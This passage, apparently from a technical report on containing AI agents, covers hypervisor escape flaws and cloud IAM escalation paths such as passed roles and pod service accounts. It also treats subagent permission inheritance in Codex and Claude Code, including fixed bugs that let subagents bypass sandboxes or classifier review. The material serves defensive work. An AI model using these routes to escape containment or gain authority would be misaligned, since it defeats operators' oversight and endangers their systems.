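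Agents are often in the same position, as in Docker's microVMs. An agent allowed to start its own virtual machine can choose the software in it and so has root there from the beginning, which meets one of the two conditions.

An attacker may not need a rented machine. Arnold warns that users who can create virtual machines on an Ubuntu computer could use Januscape to gain root there, and that operators should not consider privileged containers safe either. Ordinary unprivileged containers lack the permissions to start virtual machines. An operator who gives a sandboxed agent access to the host's KVM to run its own virtual machines should therefore keep the host's kernel as current as a cloud provider would.

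Withholding root helps only if the guest's kernel is secure. Kim told SecurityWeek that an attacker without root could first gain it through another flaw. Google's bulletins for April and May 2026 list several flaws that might serve this purpose, including one that had been in Linux since 2017. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents with strong hacking skills repeatedly escaped from virtual machines in tests that year, and that Firecracker only partly contained them.

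### ITScape, an Arm flaw that did not depend on nesting

A month before Januscape, Kim published ITScape (CVE-2026-46316), which affects KVM only on Arm processors. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* classes it as another use-after-free. The flaw is in code that simulates part of an interrupt controller, the component that passes signals from devices to the processor. Ordinary guests use that code, so turning nesting off would not have removed the flaw.

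Advisories differ on how severe ITScape is. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory for hosting companies that use its software, warns that a customer with root in a virtual machine can run code as root on the host. Red Hat describes the main effect as instability or denial of service. OSV's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with the 7.8 that Red Hat gave Januscape.

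ITScape weakens the case that nesting is the whole problem, because an operator who had avoided nesting on Arm hosts would still have needed an urgent kernel update in June.

### What an operator loses by switching nesting off

Turning nesting off removes the exposure to Januscape, Zapscape and any similar undiscovered flaw. Cozystack recommended this as a stopgap because its own virtual machines did not need nesting. Once Talos had a fixed kernel, Cozystack told users in *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) to undo the change and upgrade instead. It added that some setups had never been able to turn nesting off.

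Those setups can include agent sandboxes. Docker's microVMs need hardware virtualization, and so does Kata Containers, which gives containers their own virtual machine on a Kubernetes cluster. IBM Research points out that the cluster's computers are often rented virtual machines, in which case Kata's machines have to run at L2. MicroVMs became more important to AI companies in 2026, when OpenAI moved to them after its July incident.

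The large clouds all offer nesting, but only on some machines. Before 2026, AWS customers could run their own hypervisor only on bare-metal servers, which are physical machines without AWS's hypervisor (InfoQ, 2026). In March 2026 AWS supported nesting on three types of virtual machine. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists eighteen types, all with Intel processors. Nesting costs nothing extra, but the customer has to turn it on, at launch or while the machine is stopped. AWS takes responsibility for isolating rented machines from each other and leaves the security of the L1 hypervisor and everything inside it to the customer.

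Google Cloud also requires customers to turn on nesting for each machine, and it supports only KVM as the inner hypervisor. It does not support nesting on E2 machines, Arm machines, or AMD machines other than the N4D series. On Microsoft's Azure, nesting is generally available in every region on supported sizes, but Microsoft's *Create Azure burstable VM with nested virtualization* rules out burstable machines, which are meant for light, uneven workloads. Azure's Arm machines also lacked support in 2025, when a reader asked about them under Microsoft's *Nested virtualization on Azure*.

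An operator without nesting can use bare-metal servers, which AWS recommends considering for demanding workloads anyway, but the customer has to rent the whole machine. gVisor and ordinary containers can also run without hardware virtualization, though ordinary containers share L1's kernel with the agent. The operator could also ask the provider for a separate virtual machine for each agent. This gives strong isolation, but the machines don't inherit network rules, an identity or a shutdown procedure as nested ones do, so someone has to set these for each machine.

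The provider and a customer who runs agents in microVMs have different interests in nesting. Offering it exposes more of L0's code to attackers, which puts the provider and all its customers at risk. The customer running the agents gets most of the benefit, because an agent has to break out of L2 before it can reach L1's kernel, where the customer may keep credentials and logs.

Such an operator can reduce the risk without giving up microVMs. Nesting has to be on at L0, but L1's KVM has its own nesting setting, and turning that off stops the agents from running hypervisors inside their microVMs. If it stays on, L1 is exposed to its guests as L0 is exposed to L1. The research-computing organization EGI (2026) advised its members to treat a virtual machine that hosts others as a host when protecting it against Januscape.

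MicroVMs on a rented machine still look better than containers for an agent that isn't fully trusted, if the kernels at both levels are up to date. But two serious flaws in the same part of KVM became public within about a month, and there will probably be more.

### Designs that rely less on the host

Two research systems are designed for the case where an attacker controls the host. Both use confidential virtual machines, in which the processor and its firmware stop the host's hypervisor from reading or altering the guest's memory. This protects the guest from the host, the reverse of what a sandbox does. It can still help with containment if the protected memory holds what an agent must not change, such as its policy and its log.

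*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which places many agents in one confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and separates its components using the processor's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The orchestrator runs below it, starting agents and checking what they do. The agents run at the lowest level and have no direct access to the network or storage.

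An agent must go through the orchestrator to call a tool or contact another agent. The orchestrator checks each request against a written policy, which can name the permitted tools and limit how often an agent uses each one. The orchestrator also launches each new agent and logs the launch, so policy checks and monitoring cover the new agent from the start.

Bodea and colleagues had agents share confidential virtual machines because an AMD server can run only about 500 of these machines, and each took around 18 seconds to start. Their system, Omega, started an agent 181 times faster, and its agents together used about a tenth of the memory.

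Bodea and colleagues tested the Omega prototype without the privilege-level isolation, which they separately estimated would take at most 0.03% of running time. The speed results may well carry over to a complete version, but the tests provide no evidence that the isolation would hold against a hostile agent. Omega's threat model also assumes that a component keeps behaving as expected once the system has checked its code. That is a strong assumption for an agent, because a malicious web page can redirect it without changing any code. The tool policies limit the damage in that case.

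*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes a harsher assumption, that the agent may already control its own virtual machine's kernel. It pairs each agent's machine with a second one, the Airlock machine, which holds the policy, the credentials and the log. Both are confidential virtual machines on Arm hardware, and they run side by side rather than nested. The agent's machine can reach the outside world only through two devices, one for network connections and one for files. The Airlock machine operates both and checks every request.

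Having root access therefore does not let the agent turn off the checks. Any subagent or container it starts inside its own machine has to use the same two devices, so the file and network limits apply to it without further configuration. The agent gets only fake credentials, which the Airlock machine replaces with real ones in approved requests.

The log survives even if the agent later takes over the Airlock machine, because records go to an outside, append-only ledger. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has recorded it. An attacker could erase at most the last few seconds of other activity, such as file accesses.

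Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features, so they used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the protected mode in software. Twelve tasks with the agent OpenClaw took 7% longer on average, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, and the ledger added another 4%. They argued that Airlock is secure by analyzing its design, but did not have a capable agent attack it.

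Both systems still depend on other software and hardware being secure. Airlock relies on the firmware and on the Airlock machine's whole Linux kernel, although the agent can reach that kernel only through a narrow interface. Omega needs confidential virtual machines, and Google's bulletins for April and May 2026 include three AMD firmware flaws that a malicious hypervisor could have used to tamper with virtual machines of that type. In June, Google passed on a warning from Arm that a flaw in some Arm processor cores could let an attacker bypass memory protections.

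These designs would do more to limit the damage from a flaw like Januscape than to prevent the escape. An agent that took over the host should still be unable to read the credentials or rewrite the log. But it could crash the host, and both teams exclude denial of service from their guarantees. It could also run programs on the host, outside the policy. For that case, Abdollahi and colleagues promise only that an agent that finds another route to the network will not have the user's credentials.

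Airlock also does not cover misuse of remote services that the policy permits. If an operator lets an agent contact a cloud provider's API, the Airlock machine checks the destination and the type of web request, then adds the credential. If the agent requests a new server, its file and network rules do not apply to that server.

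## Cloud permissions when an agent launches a server: AWS, Google Cloud and Kubernetes

A server that an agent requests from a cloud provider may have permissions in the cloud account, such as the right to read stored data or start more servers. The provider's identity and access management (IAM) system controls these permissions. The server gets them from the role attached to it, rather than inheriting them from the person or agent that launched it, as a process would on Linux.

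### Principals, policies and roles

Customers manage almost everything in a cloud through the provider's API. The person or program making a request is called a principal. The provider decides whether to allow the request by checking policies, which are documents that list actions and the resources they apply to. On AWS, a principal can do only what some policy allows, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission. Most policies are attached to a principal, but a resource can have one too. For example, a storage bucket's policy can name the people who may read the bucket's contents.

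A role is an identity that a principal takes on temporarily, and it has its own policies. AWS issues expiring credentials for the role, which has no permanent password. A separate trust policy specifies who may take on the role.

AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* describes a program that needs photos from a storage bucket. An administrator creates a role with read-only access to the bucket. A developer, who is never given permission to read the bucket, launches a server with that role. Programs on the server get temporary credentials from a metadata service, and AWS renews the credentials before they expire.

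The server in this example can access the photos, but the developer can't. The administrator wants it that way, because otherwise they would have to give the developer access or store a password on the server. But the same separation can give an agent authority that nobody meant it to have, if the agent controls a server with a broader role than its own.

A server can have only one role at a time, and every program on it shares that role. If an agent runs five jobs on one server, each job gets all the permissions that any of the five needs. AWS's container service can avoid this by giving each task its own role. An administrator can attach a role to a server that is already running, so the permissions an operator saw at launch may later change.

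### Launching a server and passing it a role on AWS

AWS requires one permission to launch a server and another, `iam:PassRole`, to assign it a role. If a launch request names a role that the requester isn't allowed to pass, the launch fails.

AWS explains the risk with a user named Alice, who may launch servers and work with storage buckets. If she can pass a server a role that manages user accounts and a database, she can log in to the server and use those permissions, even though her own policies don't include them. The remedy is to list the roles Alice may pass and make sure none has more permissions than she should be able to use. Alice could still launch a server with no role, and that server would have no cloud credentials of its own.

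An operator can write the list as a name pattern, such as every role whose name starts with a certain prefix. AWS recommends against a wildcard that covers every role, because it could give someone unintended privileges. It also warns that using tags, the labels customers put on resources, to control role passing does not work reliably.

For most AWS services, the check happens once, when someone sets the service up. The service can then take on the role whenever it has work to do. A recurring job set up by an agent may therefore keep using the role for months, with no further check that the agent is still allowed to pass it.

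### Boundaries, session policies and organization-wide limits

AWS offers several ways to cap what a role can do, and they differ in whether they reach anything the agent creates.

A permissions boundary limits the permissions that a user's or role's own policies can grant, but grants none itself. In AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows storage, monitoring and servers, and her only policy lets her create users. She can do nothing, because no action is allowed by both the boundary and the policy.

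A session policy is a further limit that a program supplies when it starts a temporary session under a role. An operator could use one to start an agent under a general role and cut its permissions down for the task. The limit covers only that session. For temporary delegated access, AWS's *Understanding permissions* states that limits that work like session policies apply to the delegated session, while permissions boundaries apply to any roles created or managed during it. So an agent whose session policy keeps it out of a database can still launch a server with access to that database, unless the policy also stops the agent from passing the server's role.

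A company can use service control policies to limit permissions across its AWS accounts. It groups the accounts into a tree called an organization and can attach a policy at any level. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an account has only the permissions that every level above it allows. This limit applies to all users and roles in the account, including the root user, and an account administrator can't lift it by granting someone full access. It also applies to any role an agent later creates in the account. Of AWS's controls, this is the closest to Landlock, the Linux mechanism in which every layer of rules has to permit an action.

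Service control policies have no effect in the management account, which runs the organization, so an operator should keep agents out of it. They don't restrict the special roles that AWS services use to work together. They also don't apply to principals from outside the organization who are given access by a bucket's policy.

### A server's permissions, with and without a boundary

Suppose an operator lets an agent process images on servers that it launches itself. The agent may launch servers, create roles for them and pass those roles. It has no access to the company's backups. The agent creates a role, R, from an old template that is much too broad:

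R = {read images, write results, delete backups, create users}

The company's service control policy forbids creating users. Of the permissions that matter in this example, it allows

O = {read images, write results, delete backups, read logs}.

Without a boundary, the server can do whatever the role and the organization policy both allow:

R ∩ O = {read images, write results, delete backups}.

The organization policy has removed the right to create users, but the server can still delete the backups. Since the agent chooses the programs that run on the server, the agent can in effect delete them too.

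Now the operator requires a boundary, B, on every role the agent creates:

B = {read images, write results, read logs}.

The server's permissions become

R ∩ B ∩ O = {read images, write results}.

It can't read logs, because R doesn't include that permission and a boundary can't add it.

R ∩ B ∩ O always lies within B ∩ O, whatever the agent puts in R, so the operator doesn't have to predict which roles the agent will create. In non-amplification terms, B ∩ O is the authority that the agent may delegate, which can include permissions the agent lacks, such as writing results. In an AWS example, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users with access to storage that Zhang can't open. AWS says María is in effect trusting Zhang with the storage.

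B applies to the new role only because of a condition on the agent's permission to create roles. The condition, which uses the key `iam:PermissionsBoundary`, lets the agent create a role or change a role's policies only if that role has B as its boundary. AWS's example applies the condition to users, but boundaries also work on roles, and AWS says their main use is limiting the roles that developers create. In the example, someone forgets the instruction to set the boundary, and AWS rejects their request to create a user until they add it.

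The operator needs other rules alongside the condition. The agent must not be able to remove the boundary or edit the policy that defines it, and María denies Zhang both permissions. The agent should also be able to pass only roles that have the boundary. If it can pass an older role without the boundary, a server with that role gets every permission the role grants, up to the organization's limit.

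María's boundary also prevents the users Zhang creates from creating more users. Zhang gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full access to IAM, but the boundary still stops him from creating users. It allows him to launch servers but doesn't include `iam:PassRole`, so he can't give those servers roles. In the image example, B leaves out launching altogether, so the agent's server can't use its role to start another server.

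On AWS, the intersection rule has an exception. If a resource's own policy grants access directly to one temporary session of a role in the same account, a boundary that omits the action doesn't block the grant. A grant to the role as a whole must still fall within the boundary. An explicit denial blocks both kinds of grant. An operator who wants to be sure that the agent's servers never delete a backup should therefore explicitly deny that action rather than just leave it off the list of allowed actions.

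Much of this work is unnecessary if the agent can't create roles. An administrator can prepare two or three narrow roles in advance and let the agent pass only those. The boundary is worth setting up when an agent creates varied infrastructure and nobody can predict which roles it will need.

### Acting as a service account on Google Cloud

Google Cloud gives programs an identity called a service account, which a person can attach to a server when creating it. According to Google Cloud, any jobs running on the server then use that identity. For most services, the person attaching the account needs the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission on it. Like AWS's check on passing roles, this lets an operator allow an agent to launch servers with one narrow service account and no other.

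Some Google services used to skip this check. Users could set up certain data-processing jobs to run under a default service account without having permission to act as that account. Google says this might have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". It now requires the check, but organizations whose users depended on the old behaviour keep it until an administrator turns it off. Google has written to those organizations, and an operator should find out whether theirs is one of them before giving an agent access to such services.

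According to Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage*, some services automatically create a default service account and give it the Editor role on the whole project, the unit into which customers divide their resources. An Editor can create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. If an agent launches a server and nobody has chosen an account for it, the server may have far more authority than its task requires.

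Google recommends using an organization policy to stop default service accounts from automatically getting the Editor role, and it enforces that policy by default. An older version of the policy stops only the automatic grant, while a newer one also prevents anyone from giving a default account the role by hand. Other organization policies can block the creation of service accounts or of keys for them. By default these keys never expire, and a server with an attached service account doesn't need one.

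Many of Google Cloud's organization policies control how people may configure resources, whereas AWS's service control policies limit the actions that a role may take. A project inherits organization policies from the levels above it, but an administrator with the right permission can replace an inherited policy instead of merging with it. An agent should never have that permission. Google notes that many organization policies are not retroactive, so a default account that became an Editor before such a policy took effect keeps the role until someone removes it.

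### Creating a pod on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of computers. It starts them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together. Administrators divide the cluster into namespaces. Each pod runs as a service account, whose permissions determine what the pod can do through the Kubernetes API. A role lists permitted actions, and a binding grants that role to a user or service account.

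The rule for handing out permissions is stricter than on AWS. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. The same goes for binding a role to somebody. One can write

permissions granted ⊆ permissions held,

which is almost exactly the rule that Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966. An administrator can make exceptions through two special permissions, `escalate` and `bind`. With `bind`, for example, a user can give out a few named roles in one namespace without holding them.

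Under this rule, Zhang could not have created an account with access to storage that he couldn't open himself. But the rule covers roles and bindings, and pods follow a different one. Whoever may create a pod can choose any service account in the same namespace for it, and needs no permission on that account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create pods therefore implicitly includes the API access of every service account in the namespace. In effect,

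permissions(pod creator) = own permissions ∪ permissions of every service account in the namespace.

Suppose a namespace has one service account that reads reports and another that installs software across the whole cluster. An agent there can only create pods. It can't give itself the right to install software, because the API would reject the request, but it can start a pod that runs as the installer's account. The built-in "edit" role also allows this, which is easy to miss because someone with that role can't even view roles and bindings.

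New pods can also mount the passwords and storage volumes in their namespace. The Kubernetes developers advise treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and putting resources that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces. An agent that creates pods should therefore have its own namespace, containing only the service accounts and passwords it is allowed to use. In the example, moving the installer's account to another namespace solves the problem.

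A pod with elevated privileges can gain control of the computer it runs on, so the namespace should also enforce one of Kubernetes' stricter security standards for pods. Labels on the namespace determine which standard applies, so an agent that can edit them can relax the standard.

Kubernetes' defaults are better than Google's in one respect. If nobody names a service account, the pod uses its namespace's default account, which normally can do little more than look up which API functions exist. But if an administrator gives that account a powerful role for convenience, every pod without a named account gets the role too. Administrators can also stop Kubernetes from automatically placing account credentials in pods, but a pod's own settings override this. It therefore helps against carelessness but doesn't restrict an agent that writes those settings.

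### What reaches a new environment automatically

The three platforms have a few limits that follow the organization's structure and many that somebody has to attach each time.

| Limit | Does it cover what the agent creates? | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policy | Yes, in member accounts | Attach it once, above the agent's account |
| AWS permissions boundary | Only if the new role has it | Make it a condition of creating roles |
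| AWS session policy | No | Limit which roles the agent can pass |
| Google Cloud organization policy | Yes, unless someone replaces it lower down | Check accounts that predate it |
| Google Cloud service account | The server uses whichever one it gets | Let the agent act only as narrow accounts |
| Kubernetes roles | The pod uses its service account's roles | Keep powerful accounts out of the namespace |
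| Kubernetes resource quota | Yes, within the namespace | Set one for each namespace |

The limits that propagate are usually coarse, because one rule has to suit every team in the company. A company can ban all its accounts from creating users, but not from deleting backups if some system has to clear out old ones. More specific limits depend on the task, and somebody can forget to set them. A condition like `iam:PermissionsBoundary` is useful because it makes a request fail if the limit is missing.

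### Agents that manage cloud infrastructure

In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents could create, update and monitor virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure. They built four agents, each with a different way of controlling the cloud. The hardest creation task was to connect three machines to a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them. The agent that wrote commands for Azure's command line succeeded in every trial of the creation tasks, in 1.6 steps on average. The agent that clicked through the web portal succeeded in a third of its creation trials and needed 46 steps.

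These success rates come from GPT-4-generation models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But they show that models that struggled with many other tasks could easily launch a server. Many of the failures came from incorrect resource settings. The identity attached to a server is one such setting, so an agent could probably create an over-privileged server by mistake.

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes people and agent sessions that each observe, plan and act on the same infrastructure with no system to coordinate them, relying on the provider to reject invalid requests. Permissions are part of that shared infrastructure. On AWS, changing a role affects every server that uses it. One agent might launch a server with a suitably narrow role, and another agent in the same account might later widen that role for a different purpose. Both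 requests would be valid, but the first agent's server would gain permissions that nobody had considered giving it.

Another response is to set new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave employees broad roles because nobody could rewrite each person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the task. The paper concludes that this is feasible and that the protection should hold as agents become more capable, since an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given.

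That argument is sound for the credentials in the agent's own environment. It is weaker if the agent can launch servers, because the agent can get a withheld permission through a server's role. Software that computes permissions for a task would also have to compute which roles the agent may pass to servers.

AWS also lets companies write rules specifically for agents. Many agents reach AWS through MCP servers, which are programs that give agents extra tools. The MCP servers that AWS runs label every request they pass on, so that a policy can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company can use the label in a service control policy to deny some or all of these actions across its accounts. But programs on a server that the agent launched make their own requests with the server's role, and these requests would normally not carry the label. A rule based on the label can stop an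 agent from launching a server, but any server it does launch still needs a boundary.

### Default roles in hosted agent services

Cloud providers also sell services that host agents, and a hosted agent, like any other program, needs an identity. In 2026, researchers reported that the default identities in services from Google and AWS had overly broad permissions.

*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. The service ran each agent under a Google-managed account, and an attacker who controlled an agent could use that account's permissions. The account could read all the stored data in the customer's project and some of Google's restricted software images. Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses, and advised customers to supply their own service account with only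 the permissions the agent needs. It has also changed its deployment process for agents since the discovery.

Unit 42 also found that the credentials' OAuth scopes, which separately limit the Google services a credential can be used for, were very wide and included Gmail and Google Drive. An agent could not read anyone's email by default because the account lacked the matching IAM permissions, but the scopes would not have prevented it.

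The OECD lists the finding in a database of AI incidents and hazards as *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). "Exploited" is a little strong, because Unit 42 describes an agent that it built and deployed itself in a controlled environment, and reports no attack on a real customer.

In January 2026, XM Cyber, another security company, reported related weaknesses in Vertex AI that let a user with few permissions take over one of the service's powerful managed accounts. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

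On AWS, Unit 42 examined a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents. The toolkit automatically creates a role for each new agent, separate from the permissions of the developer who deploys it. Unit 42 found that this role covered resources across the whole account, not only the agent's own. An attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' stored conversations and download their software. The agent could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters. These have their own roles, so an agent using one acted with the interpreter's permissions, just as Alice could act with her server's.

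Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that customers should never use them in production. The recommended fix is a custom role for each agent.

Palo Alto Networks sells products that address these risks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. But both providers accepted the substance of Unit 42's findings. Their remedies rely largely on customers to read the documentation and replace the default role. A developer who tests an agent with that role and then deploys it may never replace it.

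### What IAM leaves open

IAM controls only requests to the provider's API, so a server can still be badly contained even with perfectly chosen permissions. Sending a file to an outside website doesn't go through that API, so a server with no role at all can do it if its network connection is open. Preventing this takes a firewall or a restricted network. IAM helps by controlling who may change the network's rules.

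IAM policies also do little to limit how many servers an agent may launch, so quotas and budgets have to. A Kubernetes quota, for example, can cap the number of objects in a namespace. Permissions are still needed alongside budgets, because even a cheap machine can have an administrator's credentials. This is one reason Zhu and Wang propose checking each new resource before the agent may use it.

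On AWS, a program on a server can take on a second role in another account if its own role permits this and the second role's trust policy allows it. The program then works with the second role's permissions. If the other account is outside the company's organization, the company's service control policies don't apply to what the program does there. Those policies can stop the program from taking on the role, but only if someone has written a rule that does so.

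It can be hard to trace a server's activity back to the agent that launched it. AWS's log of API requests has no separate entry for passing a role, so an investigator has to find the request that created the server and read the role from it. The server's later requests appear under that role, so the investigator needs the same launch record to connect them to the agent. The log also doesn't show what programs do inside the server.

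Finally, the server can outlast the agent. An agent's temporary credentials expire, and an operator can end its session early. But the server's credentials belong to its own role, and AWS keeps renewing them for as long as the server runs. An operator who has stopped the agent still has to find and delete the server. If that takes time, the operator can remove the role's permissions in the meantime, but this affects every server that uses the role, including any that other people depend on. The programs on the server would still keep running and stay connected to the network.

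## Subagents in coding tools: what Codex and Claude Code pass on

An agent can also get help without a new server. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let the model hand part of its task to a subagent, usually on the same machine. The model calls a tool with a description of the job. The coding tool then opens a new conversation with the same model or a different one, gives this subagent instructions and tools, and runs it until it returns a report.

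Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks whose search results and logs would otherwise fill the main conversation. Claude can start a subagent whenever a task seems to suit one. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts one only if the user asks.

Such a subagent is a second conversation run by the same program, not a child process in the Linux sense. The program normally runs outside the command sandbox because it has to reach the model's servers even when its commands have no network access. The kernel enforces the restrictions on each command, but the program sets them. Its code and settings therefore determine whether a subagent's commands get the same restrictions as the main agent's, much as with a control plane.

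A subagent may inherit some things from its parent and not others. The sandbox limits what its commands can reach. The approval mode determines when the program has to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this happens, for example, when Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox. The subagent also has tools, credentials and some knowledge of what the user wants and has forbidden.

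### Sandbox and approval mode

Codex subagents inherit the session's current sandbox policy. Users can define custom agents in files, which can set a different sandbox, such as read-only access for a code reviewer. But when Codex starts a subagent, it reapplies any choices the user made during the session, even if the file sets something else. One of OpenAI's examples is `--yolo`, an option that turns off approvals and the sandbox. A reviewer defined as read-only would apparently lose that limit if the user had chosen `--yolo`.

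OpenAI doesn't say that a custom agent's sandbox must be at least as strict as its parent's. Custom agents can override the same settings as an ordinary session, which suggests that an agent's file could loosen the sandbox if the user hasn't changed the sandbox settings during the session.

In Claude Code, a subagent's definition has no sandbox setting, so its shell commands should run in the session's sandbox if the user has turned one on. The definition can set an approval mode, however. If the main conversation is in the default mode, which asks before risky actions, the subagent's file can set one that accepts file edits automatically, which gives the subagent more freedom than its parent. A subagent gets the mode that skips permission prompts only if the main conversation has it, regardless of the setting in its file.

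If the main conversation accepts edits automatically or skips permission prompts, every subagent does the same, even if its own file sets stricter permissions. To restrict a subagent in such a session, a user has to remove tools from it or add rules that deny particular actions. Those rules apply to the main conversation and all its subagents.

### Tools and credentials

A Claude Code subagent gets most of the main conversation's tools by default, and its definition can remove any of them. A Codex custom agent uses its parent's MCP servers unless its file configures this differently.

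Both products also let a custom agent have an MCP server that its parent lacks. Anthropic's example is a browser-testing subagent whose tools the main conversation doesn't have. This doesn't necessarily break non-amplification, because the tools come from the user's configuration, not from the parent. But the parent writes the subagent's task, so the parent can use the browser indirectly. An operator should therefore count a subagent's tools as available to any agent that may start it. Companies can restrict MCP servers centrally, and Claude Code applies those restrictions to subagents too.

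Neither vendor describes a separate identity for a local subagent. When a Claude Code subagent refers to an existing MCP server by name, it shares the parent's connection, so it uses the same login. Shell commands normally run under the user's account. Removing a subagent's database tool therefore does little to protect the database if the subagent can still use its shell to read a file containing the password.

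### Instructions

A Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, so it doesn't see what the user said earlier or which files Claude has read. According to Anthropic, the parent passes on only the text of the task it writes. Most subagents also load the project's standing instructions from files called `CLAUDE.md`, but the built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip them. If Explore or Plan needs to follow a rule, such as ignoring a directory, Anthropic advises users to repeat it when they ask Claude to delegate.

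A fork, by contrast, is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including any prohibitions the user has stated. Codex custom agents have their own written instructions, but OpenAI's setup page doesn't specify how much of the conversation they receive.

Instructions from another agent also have limited authority. A Claude Code subagent follows directions from the agent that launched it, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval or can change a subagent's permissions. In June, Anthropic (2026) stopped treating messages relayed from the user's other sessions as having the user's authority. In Codex, an agent can approve actions, but only through the approval system. If the user turns on Auto-review, a dedicated subagent reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary and can approve low-risk ones.

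| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Sandbox | Inherits the session's; a custom agent can set another | Uses the session's; no separate setting |
| Approval mode | Inherits the session's; the user's choices during the session override the agent's file | Inherits the session's; the file can change it in some modes |
| Tools | Inherits MCP servers unless its file sets its own | Inherits most; its file can remove tools or add MCP servers |
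| Credentials | No separate local identity described | Shares existing MCP connections |
| User's instructions | Custom agents have their own; the rest is unspecified | The written task and usually `CLAUDE.md`; forks get everything |
| Can it have more than its parent? | Yes, extra MCP servers and possibly a looser sandbox | Yes, extra MCP servers or a looser approval mode, but it can't skip prompts unless the parent does |
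| Default nesting limit | One level | Three levels |
| Default number at once | 6 | 20 |

### Subagents in the background and on other machines

Claude Code runs most subagents in the background while the user keeps working. If a subagent needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. An answer that lasts beyond that one action, such as permission for the rest of the session, applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

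Codex treats saved approvals similarly. A code change, *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default (#13702)*, made an approval that a user saves for one subagent propagate by default, so the user doesn't have to answer the same question for each agent. But authority can then spread to parent and sibling agents as well as child agents, and a user who trusts one narrow subagent with a command may have given that command to every agent in the session. Users can avoid this by approving the action just once instead of saving the approval.

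When nobody is there to answer an approval request, Codex makes the action fail and reports the error to the parent. In November 2026 Anthropic added an optional setting with a similar effect, which denies any call that would otherwise wait for an answer, including calls in subagents. It also changed the message Claude gets after a safeguard stops a subagent, so Claude now has to try a narrower request or tell the user rather than do the blocked work itself.

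In Claude Code, a background subagent that Claude stopped starts again if Claude sends it a message, but one that the user stopped stays stopped until the user resumes it. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends. Up to twenty subagents can run at once, with no cap on the total over a session, and resuming a finished subagent doesn't count against the limit before it starts.

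An agent running on another machine gets its limits from the remote service. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version runs in isolated containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. In these respects the remote agent may have less authority than one on a developer's laptop.

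Anthropic's cloud sessions can move between machines. If any of a session's rules for denying actions or asking first can't move with it, Claude Code now drops the permissions the user granted for that session and may have to ask for them again. In other systems too, an agent that loses a prohibition when it moves should also lose the permissions the user granted while that prohibition was in place.

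### Inheritance failures the vendors have fixed

OpenAI released Codex 0.170.0 on November 18, 2026. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists "child threads losing existing sandbox restrictions" among the bugs fixed. The notes give no details of when this happened or how much access the affected subagents gained. Child processes can't lose their restrictions this way because the kernel makes them inherit their parent's, but Codex had to pass the restrictions to child threads itself.

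In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's release notes for v2.1.178 (June 15, 2026) describe a gap that let a subagent request a blocked action without review. The classifier now checks each subagent before it starts. The release also fixed a bug in the setting that removes tools from a subagent. If a user listed a whole MCP server in that setting, Claude Code ignored the entry without warning, and the subagent kept the server's tools.

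Anthropic has tightened several other rules. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code has stopped a subagent's file from turning on the prompt-skipping mode when the main conversation doesn't use it. Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code loaded MCP servers from a project's subagent files without checking whether the user trusted the folder. It can also give a subagent a separate copy of the repository to work in. In August, Anthropic (2026) extended the rules protecting the original repository to cover shell commands as well as file edits, including commands run by a session's subagents.

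These fixes show that a limit can work in the main conversation and fail in a subagent, so operators should test their limits from inside a subagent. For a database subagent that may only read, Anthropic suggests asking it to make a change and checking that Claude Code blocks the attempt. The fixes don't show which product is safer, because a vendor that finds and publishes more bugs will have a longer list.

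### One sandbox for every agent, or one each

In larger systems, the simplest design puts all the agents in one sandbox under one identity. It starts quickly, and the operator has one boundary to check and one environment to shut down. But the sandbox has to permit everything that any of its agents needs:

authority(shared sandbox) = needs(agent 1) ∪ needs(agent 2) ∪ needs(agent 3).

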